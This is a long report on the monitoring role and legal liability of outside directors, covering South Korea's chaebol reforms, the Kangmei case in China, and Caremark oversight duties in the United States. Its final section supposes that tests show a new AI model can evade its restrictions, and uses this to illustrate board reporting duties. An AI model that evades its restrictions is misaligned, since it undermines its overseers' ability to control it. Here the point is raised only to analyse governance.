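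The 19 large companies with a positive index gained 28% to 32% over the summer of 1999 relative to mid-sized companies. The 16 with a negative index gained 11% at most, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence of what investors expected, although a few unusual companies could skew the result for a group of 19.

The evidence on how companies then behaved is weaker. Better-governed companies traded just as much with their affiliates as others did. At companies with a positive index, such trade was associated with a lower market value if governance was poor, but this link weakened or disappeared if governance was good. Black and colleagues infer that better governance led to fairer prices, but they had no data on the prices themselves, and the pattern was clearest among the 18 largest groups. The link was stronger for purchases from affiliates than for sales to them, which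 makes sense because a fair price for services is often hard to establish. Hyundai Motor, for example, gave Glovis, a company the controlling family then wholly owned, exclusive rights to deliver its cars.

Fairer prices would help public shareholders without making the group richer. An earlier draft, *How Corporate Governance Affects Firm Value* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2012), also linked better governance to lower investment, slower sales growth and higher dividends. Those changes could have created value in groups that had expanded too much, as well as shifting it to public shareholders.

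Choi, Park and Yoo (2007), in *The Value of Outside Directors*, also found that independent outside directors had a strongly positive effect on performance. Foreign shareholders had a positive effect too, while chaebol or family control had an insignificant or negative one. Outside directors may therefore do more when there are also outside investors with the money and independence to support them. But Black and Kim point out that the result for directors disappears when each company is compared only with itself over time. Companies that were already better run may simply have appointed more outsiders.

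Evidence on profits is less encouraging than evidence on share prices. *Outside Directors, Ownership Structure and Firm Profitability in Korea* (2007) found that outside directors had only a weak positive effect on profitability, and that the effect was weaker where large shareholders owned more of the company. Supporters of a reform meant to constrain controlling families would have hoped for the opposite, though the study covered only the first years of the new rules.

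### Ninety-nine per cent approval

The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, publishes yearly figures on how boards vote at the largest business groups. In the year to May 2025, 9,581 of 9,618 proposals passed exactly as management wrote them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless* (2025). Boards rejected, changed or postponed the other 37. Outside directors attended between 96% and 98% of meetings, so poor attendance does not explain the result. The approval rate was 99.54% in the latest figures, published in December 2026, according to Kim's *Listed Firms With Unregistered Family Executives Pass 30%* (2026).

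Approval rates were higher where the family held more board seats and outside directors held fewer, according to Edaily's *The Larger the Family's Share, the More “Rubber-Stamp” the Board* (2026). This is consistent with outside directors constraining families, but the differences are small, since the average approval rate is above 99%. South Korea's four big banking groups have no controlling family, yet their boards approved all 168 items put to them in 2025, by The Asia Business Daily's count. Near-unanimous approval is therefore not, by itself, a sign of family control.

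Members of the controlling families increasingly work as executives without joining the board, which is more worrying than the votes because it lets them run a company without a director's legal duties. They did so at 23.1% of the groups' listed companies in 2024, 29.4% in 2025 and more than 30% in 2026. In 2025 more than half of these posts were at companies subject to special rules against enriching the family.

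The choice of outside directors also suggests that some groups want help with the government more than supervision. In 2026, 33 of Samsung's 60 outside directors were former officials, as were 21 of 28 at the food and entertainment group CJ, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). Former officials may make good supervisors, but they are also useful to a company facing prosecutors or regulators. About 55% of companies whose directors had been linked to serious governance concerns nominated them again, according to the *2025 South Korea Season Review* (2025) by ISS, a firm that advises investors on voting.

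### Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries

A 2015 merger between two Samsung companies tested outside directors much more than routine trade between affiliates did. Lee Jae-yong, the heir to the group, owned about 23% of Cheil Industries, a fashion and theme-park company. He had no shares in Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company that owned about 4% of Samsung Electronics, the group's most valuable business. In May the two boards agreed that Samsung C&T's shareholders would receive 0.35 of a Cheil share for each share they held. A lower price for Samsung C&T would give Lee a larger stake in the merged company and firmer control of Samsung Electronics.

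Samsung C&T was far above the 2 trillion won threshold, and by then the law required outside directors to hold more than half the board seats at companies of that size. Its outside directors did not stop the merger. They defended it by saying that a legal formula based on recent share prices fixed the exchange ratio. But the formula did not require the board to merge, or to do so when Samsung C&T's shares were cheap.

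The American hedge fund Elliott, which owned about 7% of Samsung C&T, campaigned against the merger. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 69.5%. It would have failed without the votes of the National Pension Service, the state pension fund, which held about 11%. Courts later convicted a former health minister of pressing the fund to vote in favour. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld a price of 66,602 won a share, 16% more than the company had offered, for shareholders who had objected and asked to be bought out. In July 2025 it confirmed Lee's acquittal on charges of fraud and market manipulation over the merger.

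A board with a majority of outside directors let the merger through even though the heir's interests plainly differed from those of the public shareholders. The only serious opposition came from an investor, but this does not show that the directors approved a crime.

### How prices could rise without "no" votes

Families may soften their proposals before the vote because they expect outside directors to object, which could reconcile the gains of 1999 with the voting record. This explanation would fit the finding that trade between affiliates did not fall but seemed to do less harm.

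The reform could also be very valuable even if outside directors blocked only a few proposals. Most items on a board's agenda are routine, and a single merger or share sale on bad terms can cost public shareholders more than hundreds of small contracts. But this benefit depends on directors resisting the largest deals, which Samsung C&T's directors did not do.

Investors may also have expected more in 1999 than they later got. The gains lasted until 2004, but the voting figures are two decades newer, and in that time families have had many chances to learn which outsiders cause trouble and stop nominating them. Deterrence seems the best explanation for the early gains, because they closely tracked families' incentive to tunnel. There is much less evidence that the directors families choose today have the same effect.

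### The Commercial Act reforms

After Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, parliament amended the Commercial Act, the country's main company law, twice in two months. The first amendment, passed on 3 July, addressed the legal problem that the Samsung merger had exposed. Directors had owed their duty of loyalty only to the company, but an unfair exchange ratio mostly moves value from one group of shareholders to another without harming the company. Directors now owe the duty to shareholders as well. The change took effect on 22 July 2025, according to Kim (2025), *Korea’s Corporate Law Reform Targets ‘Korea Discount’ Through Governance Overhaul*.

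The same amendment renamed outside directors "independent directors" and raised their minimum share at ordinary listed companies from a quarter to a third, starting in July 2026, according to the OECD. Legal 500 explains that it also tightened a voting cap in elections to the audit committee. The largest shareholder's votes in these elections count only up to 3% of the company's shares. Before the amendment, each of the family's companies had its own 3% limit when the candidate was an outside director.

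Suppose a family controls five affiliates that each own 9% of a company, and small investors own the remaining 55%. The old rule capped each affiliate's vote at 3%, so the family's 45% counted as 15%, or about a fifth of the votes if every shareholder voted. From July 2026 the 3% cap applies to the family as a whole, which reduces its share of the votes to about 5%. Even the older cap could matter. In 2025 a shareholder group won a contest for audit committee seats at a company where the controller had a majority of the shares, according to Computershare's *2025 Korean AGM Season Review* (2025).

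Parliament passed the second amendment on 25 August 2025 (Sodali, *Unpacking the next chapter*, 2025), and it took effect on 10 September 2026. It covers listed companies with more than 2 trillion won in assets, the same threshold as in 1999. These companies must now elect at least two audit committee members, up from one, separately from the other directors, and can no longer use their charters to rule out cumulative voting. Only 3.6% of companies in the Fair Trade Commission's 2025 review allowed cumulative voting, and only one, Korea Zinc, had used it to elect a director, during a fight for control between two large groups of shareholders.

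A controlling family can easily weaken cumulative voting by shrinking the board or staggering directors' terms so that fewer seats come up at once. Each share carries one vote for every open seat. If *n* seats are open, a minority with a fraction *m* of the shares can give all its votes to one candidate, while a majority that wants every seat must split its votes among *n* candidates. The minority is therefore sure of a seat only if *mn* > 1 − *m*, which means *m* must be greater than 1/(*n* + 1). It needs just over 12.5% of the votes when seven seats are open, but more than 25% when three are.

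Edaily's *Ahead of the Second Commercial Act Amendment* (2026) compared 332 large listed companies and found that they had reduced the size of their boards and added audit committee members just before the law took effect, apparently in anticipation of it. The additions may just be compliance, but they could also dilute the reform, since two separately elected members are a majority on a committee of three and a minority on one of five. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* likewise found companies changing their charters to protect existing management. It also counted 2,929 board items, of which only eight did not pass.

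In November 2026 regulators responded by telling all 826 companies on the main stock market to explain any board change that could affect cumulative voting (Park, 2026, *Korea tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections*). The rule does not forbid such changes, but having to explain them makes them more embarrassing.

The new duty to shareholders has had longer to work. Hwang (2026) reports in *The Commercial Act Amendment, One Year On* that eight in ten listed companies had changed how their boards operate within a year. Companies generally viewed the changes favourably but worried about more lawsuits. These findings rely on companies' accounts of their own procedures, and the approval rate has barely moved, from 99.62% to 99.54%. The voting reforms will have their first broad test in March 2027, when most large companies hold their annual meetings.

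## China's independent directors before and after the Kangmei judgment

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote, including who dissented and why. Researchers can therefore see which directors oppose a controlling shareholder and what happens to them afterwards. For most of that time, a director who approved everything risked a regulatory penalty at worst. In November 2021, however, a court held five independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical liable for part of a 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) award to investors.

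### A third of the seats

China's securities regulator first suggested in 1997 that companies appoint independent directors. Some companies that did so still had scandals. One was the department store Zhengzhou Baiwen, where the regulator fined an independent director 100,000 yuan for negligence. Critics compared such directors to flower vases (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*). In 2001 the regulator ordered every listed company to give independent directors at least a third of its board seats by mid-2003.

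The idea of independent directors came from the United States, but Chinese companies usually have a dominant owner. Between 2005 and 2018, the largest shareholder held 36% of the shares on average and the second largest held less than 10% (Malenko, Masulis and Wang, 2026, *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas*). The dominant owner is often the state. Government bodies or state companies ultimately controlled 63% of listed companies in 2004 and about 42% in 2012 (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*).

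Large shareholders or managers often nominate the independent directors, who can serve at most two three-year terms. A typical board has nine members, and only three are independent, which is too few to block a proposal. According to a 2004 survey, company chairs put 88% of proposals on the agenda, and other insiders supplied the rest.

Academics held 37% of the independent seats in Jiang and colleagues' sample, former officials held 28%, and executives of other companies held 14%. In the United States, such executives fill about half of independent seats. China's rules also bar anyone who represents an outside investor with more than 1% of the shares from serving as an independent director. These representatives have the strongest reason to watch the controller, but they can join the board only as ordinary directors.

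### What dissent costs a director

Jiang and colleagues collected every case between 2004 and 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals, at about 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

Researchers compared directors who disagreed over the same proposal at the same meeting, which removes differences between companies from the comparison. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and chairs and chief executives of other companies the least. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders were less likely to dissent. First-term directors were also less likely to dissent, by about five percentage points, probably because they still wanted reappointment.

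Independent directors had reason to worry about dissenting. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of other directors. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their terms ended (10.7% against 7.1%). But over the next three years, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board who had not dissented.

Du and colleagues found no such reward. They studied the written opinions that independent directors must publish on important decisions, and found objections or reservations in only 138 of 10,142 opinions between 2005 and 2010. Directors who objected gained fewer new seats at other companies. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of directors on the same board is more convincing on this point. Objections tend to occur at troubled companies, which may damage the reputation of everyone on the board, and only a comparison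 within the board allows for that. Both studies found that directors who objected were more likely to lose their seats at the company concerned, so any reward has to come from other companies.

*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, by Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, gives more direct evidence that directors feel indebted to the person who appointed them. In the published version (2015), they found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left the board, and in the last 60 days before either the director or the chair departed. Some of those directors may have been leaving because of the dispute, so the timing alone does not prove that gratitude had kept them quiet. In the working paper, Ma and Khanna report that dissenters usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. In a 2013 summary, they write that independent directors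 face a dilemma because they need a public reputation for vigilance and a private one for being friendly to controllers.

Dissent could matter even when the proposal passed. Share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% on average in the weeks around the announcement, newspapers wrote much more about the company, and banks lent it less. According to Jiang and colleagues, the regulator almost always investigated. Investors may have been reacting to the bad proposal as much as to the vote against it, and some directors may have dissented because they expected an investigation. But if dissent attracts this much attention, a controller has good reason to settle disputes before the meeting.

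### Directors with another backer

Malenko and colleagues collected 10.8 million votes by individual directors from 2005 to 2018, enough to compare independent directors with directors tied to particular shareholders. The table gives the percentage of votes that were dissents.

| Type of director | All proposals | Major related-party deals |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the largest shareholder | 0.044% | 0.050% |
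| Independent | 0.079% | 0.112% |
| Tied to another large shareholder | 0.315% | 0.782% |

Independent directors dissented about once in 1,260 votes. Directors tied to a large minority shareholder dissented four times as often, and seven times as often on related-party deals, the usual means of tunnelling. Their dissents may reflect a private quarrel between that shareholder and the controller, but the difference fits Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument that who backs a director matters more than whether the director lacks other ties.

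These directors may also keep some deals off the agenda. After 2014, companies listed in Shenzhen had to show next to each proposal how shareholders with less than 5% had voted, while companies in Shanghai put the same figures at the end of a long report. The change made opposition from small investors more embarrassing in Shenzhen, which gave more leverage to directors whose backers held just under 5%.

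Malenko and colleagues compared the two exchanges before and after the change. Their estimate implies that one such director on a nine-member board reduced related-party deals by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 6.7% of all proposals. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 0.5 to 3 points. They found no clear effect for directors whose backers held between 5% and 6%, which makes it less likely that something else in Shenzhen caused the fall.

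### Kangmei's missing cash

Ma Xingtian founded Kangmei in 1997 and listed it in Shanghai in 2001. He was its chairman, and his wife, Xu Dongjin, was vice-chair. By 2018 Kangmei was one of the five largest listed drug companies in China by revenue.

Lin Lin (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, recounts the fraud in *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China*. In late 2018 online writers noticed that Kangmei reported huge cash balances but also borrowed heavily, although a company with that much cash would normally repay some of its debt. The share price fell by the daily limit three days in a row, and in December the regulator opened an investigation. The next April, Kangmei corrected its accounts. It admitted overstating its cash by 29.9 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *How a China Pharma Giant's Founder Went From Billionaire to Criminal* (2026). Ma told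 shareholders that accounting errors were different from fraud.

The regulator concluded that Kangmei had committed fraud, overstating its cash by a total of 88.7 billion yuan in its reports from 2016 to 2018. That total adds together successive reports, so it counts much of the same missing money more than once. Some of Kangmei's real money had gone to repay the controlling shareholder's private debts and to trade in Kangmei's own shares, so the independent directors had failed to stop tunnelling as well as false accounting.

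Kangmei's auditor also missed the fraud. It gave the company clean reports for more than a decade, while its yearly audit fee rose from less than 1 million yuan before 2009 to 6.4 million in 2018. Part-time directors could hardly have uncovered forged bank balances by themselves. But the published accounts showed high cash alongside high debt, and any director could have asked about that.

### The judgment and who paid

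In May 2020 the regulator fined Kangmei 600,000 yuan, then the maximum. On 12 November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay 2.459 billion yuan to 52,037 investors. The case was China's first securities class action to include all affected investors unless they opted out. The court held Ma, several other executives and the auditor liable for the full amount, and thirteen other directors, supervisors and executives liable for 20%, 10% or 5%, depending on their degree of fault. Ma was also sentenced to 12 years in prison for market manipulation, bribery and other crimes.

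The five independent directors were in the 10% and 5% groups, which correspond to about 246 million and 123 million yuan of the award. Yicai Global's *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* reports that four of the five were university professors, and that independent directors in China earned about 81,000 yuan a year on average. The smaller sum is about 1,500 times that average.

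Kangmei ended up paying the investors. It had entered bankruptcy reorganisation in June 2021, and new investors put in 6.5 billion yuan that December, according to HKU Business School's *The First Class-Action Case and Its Lessons*. Yicai Global's *Kangmei Starts Coughing Up to Investors* reports that investors who had lost less than 500,000 yuan received cash, and those who had lost more received a mix of cash, shares and trust interests. In May 2022 the regulator's vice-chairman announced that the payments were complete, according to Caixin's *Kangmei Investors Collect $364 Million in First Class-Action Judgment* (2022).

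The directors were jointly liable with the company, so once it had paid, investors could collect nothing more from them. Kangmei could in principle have asked them to contribute, but there seems to be no public record that they paid anything themselves, whereas some of Enron's outside directors did. Neither side appealed the judgment, so no higher court considered whether part-time directors should be held to a lower standard than executives.

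### Leaving or looking harder

Outside directors at other companies began resigning well before anyone knew how the judgment would be paid. Caixin counted resignations at about a dozen companies within about a week. The number was at least 20 by 22 November, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021), and more than 30 after two weeks, as Jiang Xin and Liang Ji reported in *Diagnosing 20 Years of China's Independent Directors*. One company's controlling shareholder publicly condemned a director for leaving. An accounting professor whom a company had asked to find a candidate told the reporters that colleagues were now unwilling or afraid to serve.

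The early departures were a tiny share of China's more than 14,000 independent directors, and some of those who left may have been about to leave anyway. But resignations rose significantly in the month after the judgment, especially at companies with recent penalties or weak internal controls, where directors had the most to fear.

Resigning protects the director more than the shareholders. A resignation may warn investors that something is wrong, but a departing director can cite personal reasons, whereas a dissenter's reasons have to be published. The controller then has a large say in who fills the vacancy. If careful people refuse seats at suspicious companies, those companies may end up with directors who are less careful or have less to lose.

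In the four months after the judgment, independent directors at companies with recent penalties, regulatory inquiries and weak controls became more likely to withhold approval from proposals. This is the best evidence that fear of liability led directors to monitor companies and not only to leave, because the change came where the risk of fraud was highest. But four months is a short period, and more objections do not necessarily mean that companies changed their plans.

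A separate rise in penalties had similar effects. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang examined the new Securities Law, which took effect in March 2020 and greatly increased the fines for failing to detect false accounts. Resignations again rose most at companies with a higher risk of misreporting. Directors often dissented over financial reports before they resigned. Such dissent alerts investors, but the resignation leaves the company without a director who was willing to object.

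After the Kangmei judgment, shares in companies with recent penalties, inquiries or corrected accounts did significantly worse than others, while shares in companies with good internal controls did better. Investors may have expected directors to look more closely, but they may equally have expected more lawsuits against companies that were hiding problems.

Zhang and Li (2024), in *Do the unusual resignations of independent directors affect auditors' professional judgment?*, found that auditors charged higher fees at companies whose independent directors had resigned after the Kangmei judgment, but did not do significantly more work or issue significantly more critical opinions. The auditors seem to have treated the resignations as a sign of risk and charged for it.

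### The defences of 2022

In January 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued new rules on lawsuits over false company statements. Under Article 16, independent directors can escape liability for missing a problem outside their professional field by showing that they took care and sought expert help. A law professor, for example, could ask an accountant to examine Kangmei's cash balances. The article also protects directors who stated a reasoned objection and did not then vote in favour, and those who promptly told the regulator or stock exchange in writing that the company was obstructing their work.

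Company law could already excuse a director whose objection was recorded in the minutes, and Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissent cut a director's chance of a regulatory penalty from about 44% to 31% when the company had broken the rules. The court's rules make it clearer that directors can also protect themselves by asking for help or reporting obstruction, so a worried director no longer has to choose between resigning and risking ruin. But a director might commission an expert's report mainly to use as a defence in court.

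The Company Law of 2023 encourages companies to insure their directors, which may persuade good candidates to serve but can further weaken their incentive to be careful by reducing what they stand to lose. The law also extends directors' duties of loyalty and care to controlling shareholders who run a company without sitting on its board.

### The rules of 2023

The regulator's new rules for independent directors, which took effect in September 2023, refocused the job on conflicts of interest between the company and its controllers, directors and managers. An independent director must spend at least 15 days a year working at the company and may serve at no more than three listed companies, down from five. Lin Lin notes that the many academics on boards often lack the time to learn how a company operates. The time requirement addresses this weakness, but 15 days is still not much for a business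 as large as Kangmei.

A more important change lets independent directors block large related-party deals, which they could not do as a minority of the board. Deals large enough to require disclosure now go first to a separate meeting of the independent directors, and more than half of them must agree before the full board can vote. On a nine-member board with three independent directors, two of them can therefore stop a deal that the other seven members support. This is close to the veto over conflicted deals that Bebchuk and Hamdani recommend, except that the controller still has a large influence over who becomes an independent director.

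The nomination rules only slightly reduce controlling shareholders' influence over who becomes an independent director. Shareholders with at least 1% of the shares can propose candidates, and nobody may nominate someone with whom they have a conflict of interest. A state-backed investor-protection body can also ask shareholders to let it nominate on their behalf. When two or more independent seats are open, the company must use cumulative voting.

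With three seats open, shareholders need just over 25% of the votes cast to be sure of winning one. In Malenko and colleagues' data, the largest shareholder held about 36% of an average company, and the second- to tenth-largest together held about 22%. If only these ten voted, the nine smaller ones would have about 38% of the votes, enough for one seat but not two. They would have to agree on a candidate, though, and some may be the controller's allies. Even if they won a seat, one out of three would not be enough to stop a related-party deal.

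Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, concludes in *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* that controllers keep significant influence over nominations. The 2023 rules require every board to assess its independent directors' independence each year, but Kangmei's assessment for 2024 shows how little this review needs to cover. The board reviewed four directors' careers and signed declarations, and found that neither they nor their close relatives worked for the company, and that the directors owned none of its shares and sold it no services. The assessment did not discuss who had nominated the directors or whether they had ever opposed a proposal.

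There is little evidence yet on whether the 2023 rules have changed how directors behave. Malenko and colleagues studied votes through 2018, before both the judgment and the reforms. Public voting records may also understate any effect, because a deal that fails at the independent directors' separate meeting never reaches the board. In June 2026, Lin Lin still considered concentrated ownership the main cause of corporate scandals in China and called for further reform.

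## Personal liability of outside directors in the United States

American directors were alarmed in 2005, years before the Kangmei judgment, when former outside directors of Enron and WorldCom agreed to pay investors from their own pockets. A former head of the SEC predicted that the WorldCom deal would "send a shudder through boardrooms across America". But in *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) concluded that most directors had little to fear because, although investors often sue outside directors, someone else nearly always pays.

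### Grounds for a lawsuit

Investors who bought a company's shares or bonds can sue under securities law if the company misled them. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers false statements in the documents for a public offering, and a director can be liable for negligence. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act applies more widely, but investors must show that the director acted recklessly or intentionally.

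Under company law, shareholders can sue directors for breaching their duty of care, by being careless, or their duty of loyalty, by putting another interest ahead of the company's. Many of these are derivative suits, in which any damages go to the company.

In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the best-known case about the duty of care, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had agreed to sell the company without informing themselves properly. The case settled for $23.5 million, but the directors had only $10 million of insurance. The buyer, which the Pritzker family controlled, covered the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Trans Union's chief executive made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

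Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Almost every listed Delaware company now has one. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose six outside directors approve a $500 million acquisition after a 20-minute discussion, and the acquired business proves worthless. A shareholder brings a derivative suit against them for the whole loss. The company is solvent and has $100 million of directors' and officers' insurance.

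A court starts from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted honestly and on an informed basis. The rule will probably protect directors who studied a proper valuation before approving a purchase, however bad the purchase was. A shareholder may overcome the presumption if the directors read nothing before approving it.

Exculpation then defeats the claim for damages unless the shareholder can allege specific facts that suggest disloyalty or bad faith. For example, if emails showed that the directors knew the seller's accounts were false and chose not to ask about them, a court could treat that as conscious disregard of their duty, which is a form of bad faith.

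Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must also convince the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Even then, the company can appoint a committee of independent directors, which may ask the court to dismiss the case.

If the case continues, the company pays the directors' legal fees under its promise to indemnify them. It cannot cover damages or a settlement in a derivative suit, because it would be paying itself, so insurance covers those instead. Policies exclude deliberate fraud and illegal profits, but they can still cover a director who consciously neglected a duty without committing either.

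The insurer now offers $60 million. The shareholder's lawyers, who earn nothing if they lose, prefer this to a trial. The insurer avoids further legal bills and the risk that a court will make it pay more than the policy limit for unreasonably refusing to settle. The company receives $60 million, less the lawyers' fees. The directors pay nothing and avoid testifying.

The directors would be in much more danger of having to pay personally if the company had sold shares on the basis of false accounts and then gone bankrupt with $20 million of insurance. Investors could sue under section 11 without proving bad faith, the company could not indemnify anyone, and legal fees would use up the insurance. If some directors were rich, investors would have good reason to pursue them. Black and colleagues call this combination a "perfect storm".

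At a company with a controlling shareholder, disloyalty is the greater liability risk for outside directors. When loyalty claims against outside directors went to trial, the directors had usually favoured a controller or chief executive over other shareholders rather than enriched themselves. However, if the controller is also liable, plaintiffs can usually collect more from the controller than from the directors. At Fuqua Industries, some outside directors had to contribute to a settlement because the insurer had failed and the insider who profited from the disputed deal apparently could not pay the whole amount.

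### Thirteen cases from 1980 to 2005

No public record shows who pays when a lawsuit settles. Black and colleagues searched court decisions, news reports and SEC announcements, and interviewed lawyers at 91 firms as well as insurers, insurance brokers and pension funds. Sometimes one source reported that directors had paid, but another revealed that an insurer had paid for them.

In "Outside Director Liability" (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in which outside directors had themselves paid damages, a settlement or only their own legal fees. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone, and 1,754 of them had settled by the end of that period. Only one of the 13 cases, Smith v. Van Gorkom, involved payments after a trial. Ten concerned failures of oversight, and in nine of those ten the company was insolvent.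 One of the insolvent companies was Ramtek, a computer-graphics company where two audit committee members paid a total of $300,000, plus legal fees. Ramtek had no directors' insurance, which some Silicon Valley companies went without in the 1980s in the hope of discouraging lawsuits.

The search may have missed some cases, particularly early or confidential ones. Black had worked as an expert witness for investors in the Enron litigation and for a director in another of the 13 cases.

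WorldCom's twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million themselves, and the company's insurers paid $35 million on their behalf. The directors' share was reportedly about a fifth of their combined wealth, not counting their homes and pensions. Investigators found that the directors did not know about the accounting fraud but approved acquisitions worth billions of dollars with almost no data. Ten of Enron's directors paid investors $13 million, 10% of what they had made by selling Enron shares at inflated prices. Enron's directors paid another $1.5 million to settle a government case over employees' retirement savings.

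The investors leading both lawsuits insisted that outside directors pay some of their own money, and those in the WorldCom case said openly that they wanted to send other directors a message. These payments added little to what the investors recovered. In the WorldCom case, the outside directors contributed about 0.4% of the more than $6 billion that defendants paid in total.

Former directors of Peregrine Systems, a software company that went bankrupt, may have made a larger payment later. The company is among the 13 cases because its directors were already paying legal fees in 2005. Six former directors settled for $55.95 million in 2009. Insurers contributed, but Mondaq (2009) reports that industry experts expected a large part to come from one or more directors' own assets.

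### Later counts, Boeing and Meta

Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, found that outside directors contributed to 13 of 660 settlements, or 2%, in securities class actions filed between 2000 and 2005. They had contributed to none of the settlements in cases filed between 2006 and 2010, although 18% of those cases were still open. Insurers paid the whole settlement in 58% of the later cases and part of it in another 28%.

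Many securities suits do not name outside directors, which lowers the 2% figure. In a guest post for The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, Klausner and Hegland counted only settlements in which outside directors were defendants. The directors had paid in 12 of 409, or 3%, and all but one of the 12 involved bankrupt companies. The count excludes two people who were technically outside directors of solvent companies, one a founder and former chief executive and the other an affiliate of the controlling shareholder.

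Neither count covers derivative suits over poor oversight, but the largest recent settlements of that kind fit the same pattern. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders accused the board of neglecting safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. HeraldNet reported that insurers paid all of it and that neither the directors nor Boeing had to contribute.

Shareholders accused Meta's directors of failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook and of agreeing to a $5 billion settlement with a federal regulator to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the company's controlling founder, from personal liability. They once sought $8 billion, Hals reported for Reuters. The parties settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg had to testify. The court approved the deal in April 2026 without ever ruling on whether the board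 had used company money to shield him. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that the directors' insurance covered the payment, so the directors paid nothing themselves.

Bulan, Davis and Hingorani (2026), in *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes*, studied 164 settlements since 2019 in derivative suits that accompanied securities class actions. Only 24% included any money beyond lawyers' fees. The median amount in those settlements was $9.2 million, and the study does not separate insurers' payments from directors'. 93% of all the settlements required changes in how the company was run, sometimes including more independent directors.

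Directors are more exposed to liability when they have profited personally. Tesla's directors, for example, returned some of their pay to settle a lawsuit over that pay rather than their oversight.

### The duty to monitor

The Boeing and Meta claims rested on a duty that a Delaware court set out in its 1996 Caremark decision. Directors must make a good-faith effort to create a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and must respond to the warnings it produces. A breach requires bad faith, so exculpation does not protect directors who commit one.

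Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made the duty more demanding. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The company's managers had food-safety procedures, but its board had no food-safety committee and received no regular reports on the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had received no regular safety reports and had not acted after the first crash, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

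Such claims still seldom succeed. Shareholders must describe specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question directors under oath. A board that receives and discusses regular reports has usually made a good-faith effort, even if the reporting system works badly. But token monitoring may no longer be enough. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* describes a recent Delaware decision involving the credit-reporting company TransUnion. The decision indicates that directors can be at risk if they create a reporting system and then, in bad faith, fail to follow up on its reports.

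Claims that survive the early stages tend to settle. The Meta case was the first Caremark claim to reach trial, almost 30 years after the original ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Directors therefore have few judgments from which to learn how much monitoring is enough.

### A company whose main risk is AI safety

Few court decisions discuss how the Caremark duty applies to AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by NACD, an association of company directors. But like Blue Bell, a company that does little except develop advanced AI has one central risk. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that when a company has a single line of business, courts may treat a risk as mission-critical if it arises from laws governing that business. California's SB 53,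 which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, is such a law. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that the Caremark duty already leaves boards exposed if their companies use AI that improves itself.

To limit the risk of liability, the board of such a company would probably need a safety committee and regular reports on dangerous capabilities and incidents. It could not let managers decide what to report. Suppose tests show that a new model can evade its restrictions. If the results never reach the directors because the company has no reporting procedure, the case looks like Boeing's. If the directors read the results and deliberately ignore them, shareholders have strong evidence of bad faith.

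Suppose the directors question the safety team for two hours, hear the chief executive's reasons for releasing the model anyway, and approve the release. The business judgment rule would probably protect them even if the model later caused a disaster. The duty to monitor therefore gives directors much more reason to find out about dangers than to overrule a leader who accepts them.

Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company rather than the public, so Boeing's settlement money went to Boeing, and the families of crash victims had to bring their own claims. If an AI product harmed outsiders without costing its maker fines, damages or sales, shareholders would have little to recover. Delaware's decisions also do not bind courts in Texas, where SpaceX, the owner of xAI, is incorporated. SpaceX requires shareholders to hold at least 3% of its shares to sue on its behalf, which would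 rule out most of them.

### What is left to lose

Black, Cheffins and Klausner argue in a companion paper, *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis*, that this near-zero personal liability is justifiable. Outside directors work part-time, and their pay is modest compared with the losses a large company can suffer, so even a small chance of ruin could drive away capable people and make those who stay too cautious. Fear of lawsuits was already a leading reason for refusing board seats in 2005, although few directors had ever paid anything. The resignations that followed the Kangmei judgment in China suggest that the risk of liability can drive directors away.

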